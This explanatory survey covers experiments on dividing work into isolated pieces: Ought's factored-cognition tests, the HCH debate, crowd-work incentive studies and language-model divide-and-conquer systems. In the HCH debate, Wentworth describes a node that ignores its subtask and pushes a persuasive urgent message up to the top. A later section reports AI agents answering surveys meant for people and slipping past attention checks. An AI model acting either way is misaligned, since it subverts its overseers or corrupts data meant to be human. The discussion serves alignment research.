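One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert defending it quoted the review calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Both phrases fit teenagers, but the reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised this from scattered details, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college. The opposing expert could quote only 200 characters, and no short passage showed that the activists were in their twenties.

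As Ought describes it, the claim looks more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the rest of the review as well. A judge who sees only the quotation can reason well and still be wrong, so neither more careful judges nor more votes would solve the problem.

In another argument the problem was a missing step. The claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Each seemed relevant, but none established that the reviewer was glad because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer was glad because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and no quotation could show that the step was missing.

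True claims also fared badly. One review praised a film about a woman worn down by other people's rudeness by retelling her bad days at length: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver revving his engine in a traffic jam, a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no sentence in it states that the film is good.

To study mistakes like these, Ought used a rule between the extremes, under which nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. In eight of the nine false claims, the judges overlooked that key evidence was missing, and in eight of the nine, the individual steps were too complicated. Among the 12 true claims, indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the failures, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight.

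Ought's remedies include letting the opposing expert explain what is wrong, which would help with the missing step, and building larger trees with simpler steps. But larger trees are risky when every step has to pass. The arguments with subclaims had about four steps on average, and the loss of 14 of 24 true claims is consistent with judges rejecting each sound step independently about one time in five. Ought hopes eventually to use trees of depth five. With three subclaims under each claim, such a tree would have 121 steps, and judges could reject only about one sound step in 175 for even half of the true claims to survive.

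### Programming with the division done in advance

A study of programming had much better results. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers work for 205 minutes on part of an online shopping application. Half worked alone with their usual tools. The others worked in two crowds of seven, through a system that gave each person one function at a time, chosen at random. The developer read a description of what the function should do, picked one missing behaviour, and wrote a test and then the code for it. Anyone who didn't submit the piece within 15 minutes lost it. Other members of the crowd reviewed each submission, and their ratings counted towards a public leaderboard.

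The researchers used hidden tests to check the application's 39 behaviours. Developers working alone completed 5.28 on average, and the crowds completed 29.5. Seven people therefore completed between five and six times as many behaviours as one, but each person in a crowd completed 1.2 per hour, compared with 1.6 for a developer working alone. Four reviewers who didn't know which group had written the code rated its quality about the same.

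Aghayi and LaToza also report that newcomers finished their first task in 44 minutes when working in the crowd and 164 minutes when given ordinary tasks. Much of that gap comes from task size, since the first task averaged seven lines of code in the crowd and 51 otherwise. The time until a developer first wrote any code is a fairer comparison, and it shows a smaller lead for the crowd, 39 minutes against 52.

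The crowd rejected 89 of the 224 submissions it reviewed, and only 54% of the code that developers submitted was still there at the end. Its members spent about 40% of their time on things other than writing or reviewing code, such as reading messages, answering questions, skipping tasks and taking breaks. These losses are modest given that the approach let seven strangers work on one program at once.

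The crowd had an advantage over the relay players because people who understood the whole application had already divided it into functions and described each one. Both groups in the study received the descriptions, but only the crowd received definitions of each function's inputs and outputs. Aghayi and LaToza didn't count the effort of preparing these materials. They report that in another project, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing for a crowd of six, who then worked for four weeks. If everyone worked full-time, that is one person-week of preparation for every six person-weeks of crowd work, though some of the preparation was design that any project would have needed.

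The crowd's members weren't completely isolated either, since they could ask one another questions, and all of them read or answered some. The study had only two crowds and no ordinary team of seven for comparison, so it can't show how much of the lost productivity came from small pieces and how much from having seven people on one job. It also left out maintenance, where a developer may have to find a fault in somebody else's program, which the 41 relay players failed to do.

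### Giving each worker a summary of the whole

Another way to deal with scattered evidence is to give every worker a summary of the whole. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) study how workers can find the most important scenes in a novel or a film. Workers can't tell how much a scene matters to the plot from that scene alone, and reading the whole novel would take each of them hours. In this system, workers summarize small parts, and other workers combine those summaries into summaries of larger parts, until one summary covers the whole work. Workers then use the summaries to judge each scene's importance.

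Verroios and Bernstein tried this on a 4,000-word story and a 100-minute film. The workers' ratings were nearly as accurate as those of people who had read or watched the whole thing, and much better than those of workers who saw separate segments without summaries. They also had a crowd solve a puzzle of 462,000 interlocking pieces in the same way.

This works by giving up some of the isolation that factored cognition requires, since each worker now knows what the larger story is about. Summaries also suit this task unusually well, because they are likely to include the scenes that matter to the plot. A detail like the age of the activists matters only once somebody claims that they are in high school, so a person summarising the review beforehand would have little reason to include it. To help Ought's judges, a coordinator would probably have needed a new summary for each claim, written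 by people who knew the claim.

*Context Trees* keeps the overall picture in written summaries. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) applies a related idea to collecting advice from many sources. Its premise is that projects such as Wikipedia depend on a few people who keep track of how everything fits together. It tries to replace those people with a computer system that assembles small contributions from workers who each see only a part. One question put to the system, according to Carnegie Mellon University, was how to unclog a bathroom drain. Advice on drains is easier to assemble than many other answers because one remedy can usually be added without changing another.

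### Wentworth's case against splitting hard problems

In 2022, Wentworth argued that the relay shouldn't have been necessary to show that people are bad at dividing hard intellectual work, because this is evident every day in ordinary companies. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He wrote that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies are still incompetent because good coordination and good ways of passing work between people are scarce. He said he was deliberately presenting his intuitions in a one-sided way.

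One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. She knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. He expects them to write a worse contract than one person who understands both. He has also seen that product designers who can write code do far better than a designer and a programmer working together. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he thinks they still have no good general solution.

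A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams agreed. Ten people can design a better device than one, he wrote, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their understanding overlaps. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and someone has to know about both to see that. He thought replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

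The obvious reply is that companies split work and get more done by hiring. One reader pointed out that among start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, practically all that sold for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success often leads to hiring rather than the other way round, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He accepted that some work divides well, including production lines and much of what competitive markets do, and he was more optimistic about mathematics. But he claimed that using this method to align AI requires nearly every part of the problem to be divisible, and that a single part people can't divide properly could spoil the result.

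That argument is stronger than the comparison with bureaucracies, and it fits the experiments better. The microtask crowds did well on work that somebody had already divided, so people can complete small pieces of a larger job. The relay players did badly when they had to work out how to divide the work themselves. But they were beginners with no coordinator, and each problem got an average of seven turns, so the relay is weak evidence that they could never have learned to do it.

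Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, questioned whether human organisations are a good guide to HCH. Nearly all economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that their members want different things. Dai asked why it would not be enough that the copies in HCH want the same thing and that an unlimited number of them can work for free.

Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though almost everyone wanted the company to succeed. Working out who contributed what is hard even when nobody is trying to take too much credit. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million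 chance of catching the virus. The payments let each person take account of a choice's effect on the others without a meeting. They weren't meant to stop cheating, since the housemates trusted one another to be honest. Dai didn't dispute this, but said that conflicting interests would add further losses, and that the work of finding out how choices affect others matters less when labour is free.

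Wentworth also described how a tree of well-meaning people could go wrong. Someone near the bottom might ignore the subtask and send back an urgent message for the person at the top, with an argument to support it. If the argument is persuasive enough, each person who reads it passes it on, whether or not it is true. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the ones people find hardest to resist will reach the top.

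Shah thought that copies of one AI model could adopt elaborate procedures more easily than any company can. A company has to teach its procedures to each employee, whereas somebody can work out a procedure for the model once and every copy can follow it. He also thought the copies could form organisations vastly larger than any that exist. Size didn't impress Wentworth, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He accepted the point about procedures, but said that if so much depends on them, testing them with people should be a high priority.

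Ought's experiments had gone some way towards that, and Wentworth credited them for it. By then Ought was working on something else. It described itself in its *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in August 2022, as an applied AI lab of ten people building Elicit, a research assistant designed around supervising a model's reasoning, not only its result.

More experiments with people might not have settled the argument. Shah agreed that, on his view, iterated amplification could work even if no group of people with limited time could ever solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. He didn't expect a small number of people to manage that without tricks such as automating the division of questions or storing strategies for reuse. As he understood it, Ought had looked for experiments whose success would support a case for safety, and had not designed them so that failure would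 rule out factored cognition.

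## Experiments on pay and effort in crowd work

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk often earn a few cents per task and may never work for the same employer again. Researchers can offer different workers different pay for the same task, so they have used the site to study what makes people do this kind of work carefully.

### Paying more

In 2009, Mason and Watts ran two early experiments on how pay affects crowd work. In one, workers put traffic-camera pictures in chronological order, and in the other they searched for words hidden in a grid of letters. Workers did more tasks when the pay was higher, but they didn't do them any better. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first figure one sees. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to do it better.

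The form of payment did affect quality. Workers paid only for completing a whole puzzle did better work, for less money, than workers paid for each word. One likely reason is that the last few words are the hardest to find, and a worker paid by the puzzle who skipped them earned nothing for that puzzle.

Bonuses for good work had mixed results at first. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the size of the bonus affected neither quality nor effort, but changing the bonus between two similar tasks affected both. This fits the idea that workers judge pay against the last amount they saw.

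Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared 14 financial and social incentive schemes on a task in which workers read material and classified its contents. Most schemes made little difference, but workers were more accurate when a scheme combined money with a reason to think about how their peers would answer. Of the four schemes that tied pay to performance, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers had a clear effect.

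Paying workers for agreeing with each other has some practical support, but workers can share a bias. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tests a remedy called peer truth serum, which pays a worker for matching a peer's answer and pays more when that answer was expected to be rare. If 99% of photos are acceptable, two workers who both call a photo bad earn far more than two who both approve one. In the experiments, this corrected the workers' biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

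Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult real-world task and found that an employer can use financial incentives to get the work done faster but less well.

### When a bonus improves the work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, studied why bonuses had helped in some experiments and not in others. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and had 1,000 workers proofread it. Everyone earned 50 cents. Some workers also got a dollar regardless of how they did, and others got a dollar if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Each worker did the task once, so the experiment measured the quality of work and not the quantity.

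Workers who had to earn a $1 bonus and workers who all received one found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. But fewer than half of the workers who had to earn the dollar got it, so each additional mistake found cost about 36 cents, compared with 77 cents when everyone got the dollar.

It is odd that an unconditional dollar helped at all, given what Mason and Watts found. Ho and colleagues suggest that no payment on Mechanical Turk is unconditional, because an employer can reject bad work, and the worker then loses the fee and has a lower approval rating. They tested this by telling some workers that finding one mistake would guarantee their pay. Among workers with no performance bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

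They turn this into a formula. A worker chooses the quality q that maximises

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus, c(q) is her cost of producing work of quality q, and the two probabilities are her guesses at how likely she is to get each payment. With higher base pay, she loses more if her work is rejected, so she works harder if she isn't sure how good it has to be. According to Ho and colleagues, in most earlier experiments the task was easy or the instructions had already given workers an idea of what was expected.

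The formula doesn't explain why, among workers with guaranteed pay, those who got the unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more mistakes than those who didn't. Neither group had any reason to fear rejection, though perhaps they didn't quite believe the guarantee.

Two follow-up experiments varied the bonus. With 585 workers, a dollar bonus for finding 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found produced similar improvements, but a dollar for finding 100% produced no clear improvement, possibly because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find five mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25%, although the two targets were nearly the same in an article with 20 mistakes. Stating a low target as a number apparently made it clear how little work the bonus required.

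Among 451 workers, a bonus of five cents had almost no effect, but workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar of bonus. This helps explain the earlier results. Shaw and colleagues offered bonuses of only three cents on a base of 30. Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, and their bonuses of 4 to 32 cents were on a base of one cent, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers' full effort.

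Ho and colleagues then tried three other tasks with the same base pay and a one-dollar bonus for accuracy:

| Task | Workers | Link between time and quality without a bonus | Effect of the bonus on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find spelling mistakes | 1,000 | 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Say whether two pictures are identical (20 pairs) | 800 invited | 0.17 more right answers per extra minute | Clear improvement |
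| Copy out handwriting | 220 | None detected | None detected |
| Write down speech in heavy accents | 400 | None detected | None detected |

"Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork" concludes that a bonus improves quality only if a task is effort-responsive, meaning that workers can do it better by trying harder. Workers copying handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing accented speech got only 75.4% of the words right, but trying harder doesn't help much if a word is unintelligible.

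The same condition applies to spot checks. Ho and colleagues told workers on the speech task to expect checks on five of the ten clips. Checking more clips wouldn't have helped, because the bonus needed to make care worthwhile grows without limit as the benefit of care approaches zero.

Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at a fixed rate before offering a bonus, to see whether workers who take longer do better. The trial is cheap but can mislead, because conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate, in which case paying a careless worker to slow down might achieve nothing. Their own comparison across tasks covers only four tasks, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove cause and effect.

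### Effort in a group

In these experiments, each worker's pay depended on her own work. People tend to try less hard when they pool their work, which psychologists call social loafing. It corresponds to free-riding in the theory of teams, and it appears even when no money is involved.

In 1979, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Students who believed five others were shouting with them were only about three quarters as loud as when they shouted alone. Nobody else was actually shouting, so the drop came from reduced effort and not from people interfering with one another.

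In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed 78 studies of social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into group work than into work they do alone. They found a moderate drop in effort on average, across many kinds of task. The drop shrank or disappeared when somebody could identify and evaluate each person's contribution. A coordinator who combines many answers into one result should therefore record which agent gave each answer, and tell the agents about the record.

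The review also found that people loafed when they expected their colleagues to do well, but not when they expected them to do badly. This matches the theory's prediction for voters but is the opposite of its prediction for a long chain of necessary steps. Most of the experiments used short tasks in which the members' efforts added up, so they provide little evidence about such chains.

### The balloon contest

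People have to hear about a task before they can work on it. In 2009, DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered a prize to the first team to report all their locations. An analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had said the problem was impossible to solve with conventional intelligence methods. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited almost 4,400 people in about a day and a half and won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

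Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, describe how the team did it. They set aside v = $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received half of that, the person who had recruited the finder received half as much again, and so on up the chain. Someone d steps above the finder received

v/2ᵈ⁺¹

If Ann recruited Ben, Ben recruited Cat and Cat found a balloon, Cat got $2,000, Ben $1,000 and Ann $500. The team kept the other $500. For a chain of r people, the payments add up to v(1 − 1/2ʳ), where v is $4,000. Each new payment is half of what remains, so the total is always below $4,000, however long the chain gets.

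Under an ordinary prize, anyone who spreads the word creates a rival. Suppose Ann, Ben and a third person are looking for one balloon and are equally likely to find it. Ann and Ben each have one friend they could tell, and that friend would be as likely to find the balloon as anyone else. If the finder got the whole $4,000, telling her friend would lower Ann's average reward from $1,333 to $1,000. Under the MIT scheme, Ann's average reward is:

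| | Ben keeps quiet | Ben tells his friend |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps quiet | $667 | $500 |
| Ann tells her friend | $750 | $600 |

Ann does better by telling her friend, whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. If both tell, each ends up with $600 instead of the $667 they would have had if both had kept quiet, so the scheme creates a prisoner's dilemma that works in the organiser's favour. Pickard and colleagues prove that recruiting everyone remains each person's best choice as long as the others do the same and nobody controls access to more than half of the population. If recruits search places that nobody else would have searched, they don't compete with the recruiter, who gains by telling them and loses nothing.

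The finder's share is the same however long the chain, so a recruit gains nothing by registering separately to cut out the person who told her. But she can gain by inventing recruits. If Cat recruits a fictitious friend and reports the balloon in the friend's name, she collects $2,000 as the finder and $1,000 as the recruiter, while Ben's share falls to $500. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this, perhaps because the contest was too short for people to think of it. A scheme that ran for months would need to verify identities.

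Each participant recruited 0.93 others on average, leaving out those who neither recruited anyone nor had a recruiter. Chains shrink at that rate, so the MIT team also depended on people who came to it directly. They started 845 recruitment trees, the largest with 602 people and the deepest with 14 levels. In 56% of cases, the person recruited nobody, while most chains in an earlier email search without such rewards had dropout rates of 60–68%. This suggests that the rewards may have helped, but the settings differed, and the team didn't randomly offer some people an ordinary prize.

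Other organisers have copied the scheme. *Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization* (2014) describes a hunt for five knights in British parks, with £1,000 for the finder, £500 for the recruiter and £250 for the recruiter's recruiter. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) applies the scheme to finding people with good ideas for an innovation contest. An ordinary referral fee rewards people for telling someone who might have an idea, while the halving scheme also rewards them for telling someone who might know such a person.

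### Workers who use a language model

For much crowd work, the coordinator wants a person's own judgment, so it matters how the worker got the answer, as it doesn't when the task is to find a balloon. Workers can now get an answer from a language model in seconds. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that Mechanical Turk workers had used a model for 33–46% of their summaries of medical abstracts.

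More recent estimates of model use vary greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 about privacy and drones. They suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, had used a model, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They relied on signs such as pasted text and could not confirm their suspicions. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, so past approval evidently didn't screen out these workers.

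Spot checks give workers less reason to take care when they can submit a language model's answers instead. In the earlier example, a dollar's worth of care raised accuracy from 60% to 95%, and a bonus of $28.57 made it worthwhile when the coordinator checked one answer in ten. Suppose a free model is right 90% of the time. Care then adds only five percentage points, so the bonus has to be $200. If the model is as accurate as a careful person, no bonus is large enough, because the checks reward accuracy and the worker can get the same accuracy without the effort.

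Model use undermines pay for agreement more. If workers answer yes-or-no questions and the model gives all its users the same answer to each one, two model users always match, two careful workers match 90.5% of the time, and a careful worker matches a model user 86% of the time. Once about a quarter of the workers use the model, a worker is more likely to match a random colleague by using it too, so a larger bonus for matching makes careful work less attractive. The 2023 estimate of model use on Mechanical Turk was already above that level, though it was for summaries, not yes-or-no questions.

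Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, which subtracts the agreement expected between answers to different questions, doesn't fix this. If half the true answers are "yes" and the model says "yes" half the time, two model users score 0.50 and two careful people score about 0.41. The model acts as a shared cue, as question length did in the earlier example. Workers use different models and word their requests differently, so their answers won't always match, but there is evidence that they converge. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a homogeneity score of 45.6% for summaries they classified as machine-written and 27.1% for the rest.

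They also tested ways to stop workers from using a model, in an experiment with 720 people on Prolific. Asking workers directly not to use one, and showing the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vaguer request for a summary "in your own words" had little effect. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who had left the clearest traces of using ChatGPT admitted it.

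Such measures can make the remaining cases harder to catch, because a worker who can't paste has to retype the model's answer, which removes one of the best clues. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking open-ended check questions, because models easily pass the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree". Some AI agents can now fill in a web survey without human help. The ones Xu and Malkin tried often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but a coordinator can't count on that. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that different models fail different parts of attention checks, so a check that stops one agent may let another through.

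Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 44% had seen signs of language models in their crowdsourced data. Nearly all of those had anticipated it, but half were unsure what precautions to take.

Whether a coordinator should try to stop workers from using a language model depends on what she wants. In the Prolific experiments, summaries that looked machine-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, while the others kept 31.2%. Directly asking people not to use a model also lowered the number of keywords in the summaries they apparently wrote themselves. A coordinator who only wants good summaries might do better to use a model herself. One who wants several independent opinions has a harder problem, because five workers may all send her output from the same model.

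## Experiments with language models that each see one piece

Experiments like Ought's are much easier to run with language models than with people. A copy of a model starts with no memory of the larger task, takes seconds per turn and doesn't have to be recruited. Ought's relay had time for at most 288 turns, while the largest experiment described here used more than three million.

### A million moves without a mistake

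Meyerson and colleagues tested their voting scheme on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research found that a single model writing out the whole solution usually succeeds with up to five or six disks and almost always fails with more.

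Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, a system in which each agent makes one move. The agent gets the rules, the previous move, the current position and a short strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next agent.

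Every agent was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. On a random sample of moves, small models were about as reliable as more advanced reasoning models. GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so using one agent per move would have led to about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. When a move had to lead by three votes to be accepted, there were no mistakes.

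That took at least three calls to the model per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Extra votes added almost nothing to the cost because few moves needed them. Meyerson and colleagues had projected beforehand that using GPT-4.1 mini for the full run would save thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discards suspicious answers, meaning any in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average slightly shorter than an English word). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one, the model wrongly concluded that three moves were legal when following the strategy leaves exactly one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

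If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the entire puzzle. This happened far more often when the program accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors but not all, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Luckily, those answers also disagreed about the resulting position, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates. In Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle, by contrast, the agents kept voting for the same wrong move.

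MAKER shows that small agents can carry out a known plan for a very long time, but not that they can find one, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the division into single moves and the information each agent had to pass on. They acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, which they chose to test execution separately from insight. They leave open how to find a good division.

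Their preliminary experiment on multiplication goes a little further, because the agents also had to work out how to split each problem. With enough voting, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But schoolbooks contain many ways to split a multiplication, so a model has already seen many of them.

### Dividing a long text

Reading is another natural place to try division, because a long text comes in pieces already. A coordinator can cut it into chunks, give each chunk to one agent and merge the agents' notes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three ways in which this can go wrong. They write the share of the ideal score that the system keeps as a product:

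share kept = division × merging × reading

The first factor is the best score anyone could get from perfect notes on every chunk, as a share of the ideal score. The merging factor is the share of that best score the coordinator gets from the same notes. The reading factor is the share of the coordinator's score that remains when the agents' real notes replace the perfect ones. If the factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the system keeps their product, about 65% of the ideal score.

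Suppose agents must find the second smallest number in a long list, and each sees only one chunk. If each agent reports the second smallest number in its chunk, the right answer may be missing from the reports, and the coordinator can't recover it. If they each report their two smallest numbers instead, the coordinator has everything it needs. Xu and colleagues had a language model act as a planner and write the instructions for the agents and the coordinator, and it changed the agents' task in this way, asking for the two smallest numbers instead of the second smallest. Its instructions also worked better than simply asking each agent to do the original task on its own chunk.

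The best approach depends on which loss is largest. When the task is only to look up one entry, all three losses can be small, and a good model does well whether or not the text is split. When the answer depends on connections between chunks, splitting the text loses those connections, and better agents can't recover them. When the text is so long that a single reader gets confused, splitting it helps.

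Xu and colleagues prove that dividing a text into chunks must outperform a single reader past some length if the single reader's loss grows faster than in proportion to the text's length, while each chunk adds no more than a fixed loss. But both may be doing very badly by that length, because the proof measures loss on a logarithmic scale, where a loss that grows in proportion to length can mean a score that shrinks exponentially.

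Their experiments show that division can win while the scores are still useful. They used texts of 128,000 tokens, somewhat longer than the first Harry Potter book, and compared reading the whole text at once with reading chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The scores run from 0 to 1, though the measure differs between tasks:

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, best chunk size | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, best chunk size |
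|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find, say, the second smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character in a dialogue | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o, the stronger model, scored 0.33 on the number task when it read the whole list. Both weaker models in the table beat that score at every chunk size. On the lookup task, GPT-4o was already perfect, so division could at most help the weaker models match it. Xu and colleagues report that divided systems matched or beat the best single reader on every task except naming the masked character. That task depends on how characters talk to and about one another across the whole script, and Llama's score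 on it fell to 0.04 with the smallest chunks.

The setup of these experiments favours division in two ways. First, the table uses the best chunk size for each task, which a coordinator wouldn't know in advance, although Xu and colleagues could usually find a nearly optimal size by trying each one on five documents. Second, the comparison with GPT-4o splits the input only for the weaker models. It shows that division can make up for a weaker model, but GPT-4o might have done better still if its input had also been split.

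### Models that choose the division

The best places to cut a text depend on the question, so dividing it into equal chunks is crude. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) lets the model decide where to cut. The text is a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it, split it and send pieces to further language model calls.

The programming environment accounts for much of the benefit. Even without further calls, the model can handle texts beyond its context limit and beats other general-purpose methods in most of the tests. The extra calls help when nearly every line matters. In a test called OOLONG, for example, the model has to classify each item in a long list before it can answer questions about the list. It can use further calls to have each line read for its meaning. Otherwise it has to write code that looks for keywords, which is much less accurate when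 the same idea can be worded in many ways.

On hard tests of this kind, a recursive GPT-5 mini did better than the larger GPT-5 reading the input directly, and cost less per question, according to the summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and reported redundant calls, incorrectly formatted answers, long delays and very high token use.

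*Recursive Language Models* also tested the model on problems whose subproblems depend on one another. When the researchers gave it explicit hints about how to divide a problem, it could reliably map out the subproblems and solve them in order. As with MAKER, the agents did well once somebody had told them how to divide the work.

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tried to teach a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where to split a task. The model could only read a passage of a document or start a fresh copy of itself with a subtask written in its own words. Each copy had a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

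Without training, models used these tools badly. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and the untrained Qwen model sometimes tried to read the whole document in one context even when it couldn't fit. At other times they passed the original question to a copy unchanged, which would stop Hugh's machine from ever answering. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly but far too often. It used up $300 on a test of 100 questions, and its counts were still too high.

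Sandlund therefore trained the Qwen model on worked examples. For questions where order doesn't matter, the examples split the document in half repeatedly, then add up the results. When order matters, each copy reads one passage, updates a running record and hands the rest of the document to the next copy. The copies also learned to read a little past the end of their passage to avoid cutting an item in two.

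Even with these patterns, the model at the top has to work out what to ask for. One training question was how many sections of a text contain more sentences with a proper noun than without. A copy that sees only part of a section can't answer that, so it has to report both counts for each section instead. The model at the top has to realise this and write an instruction that stays intact through several levels of delegation.

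The next table compares the trained model with GPT-5.4, which read each document whole. RULER is an older set of tests that includes finding facts hidden in a text, tracking variables and counting words.

| Document length in tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG: GPT-5.4, whole document | 0.718 | 0.666 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
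| OOLONG: trained small model, in pieces | 0.606 | 0.540 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.470 |
| RULER: GPT-5.4, whole document | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| RULER: trained small model, in pieces | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.858 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on OOLONG once documents exceed 40,000 tokens. "Roughly matches" would be fairer, since the small model is nine points behind at 160,000 tokens. But there were only 30 questions at each length, so that gap is about three questions. The improvement over the same model without training is clearer. At 40,000 tokens, the untrained model scored 0.388 when it read the whole document, and the trained one scored 0.535.

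On RULER, the small model falls further behind as documents get longer. At 320,000 tokens it still found every hidden fact, but its score for tracking variables, where each copy depends on the one before, had dropped from 1.00 to 0.64, and its score for finding the most common words from 1.00 to 0.18. It did badly at finding common words because the copies passed on too little information. If each copy reports only the words that stand out in its own passage, a word that is fairly common everywhere can be missing from all the reports.

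The model had trained only on documents of up to 14,000 tokens, so some of what it learned carried over to much longer ones. But it learned the methods from examples rather than inventing them. Sandlund also tried training by reward, which made the results worse, partly because it wasn't clear how to reward each copy.

### Stating what goes in and what comes out

A well-chosen piece can still fail if the agent doesn't know what it will receive or what it should return. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters using skill packages, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job, such as scanning software for known weaknesses. An agent can load the instructions into its own context and follow them, or give the job to a subagent, a fresh copy that sees only the instructions and whatever the main agent sends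 it.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the two methods on 64 long tasks from a test called SkillsBench. With the packages people had written for the test, loading the instructions worked at least as well as using subagents for every model. Few of those packages specified what information the job needed or what it should produce. When the researchers used new packages that specified both, subagents did better, and the smaller models gained the most.

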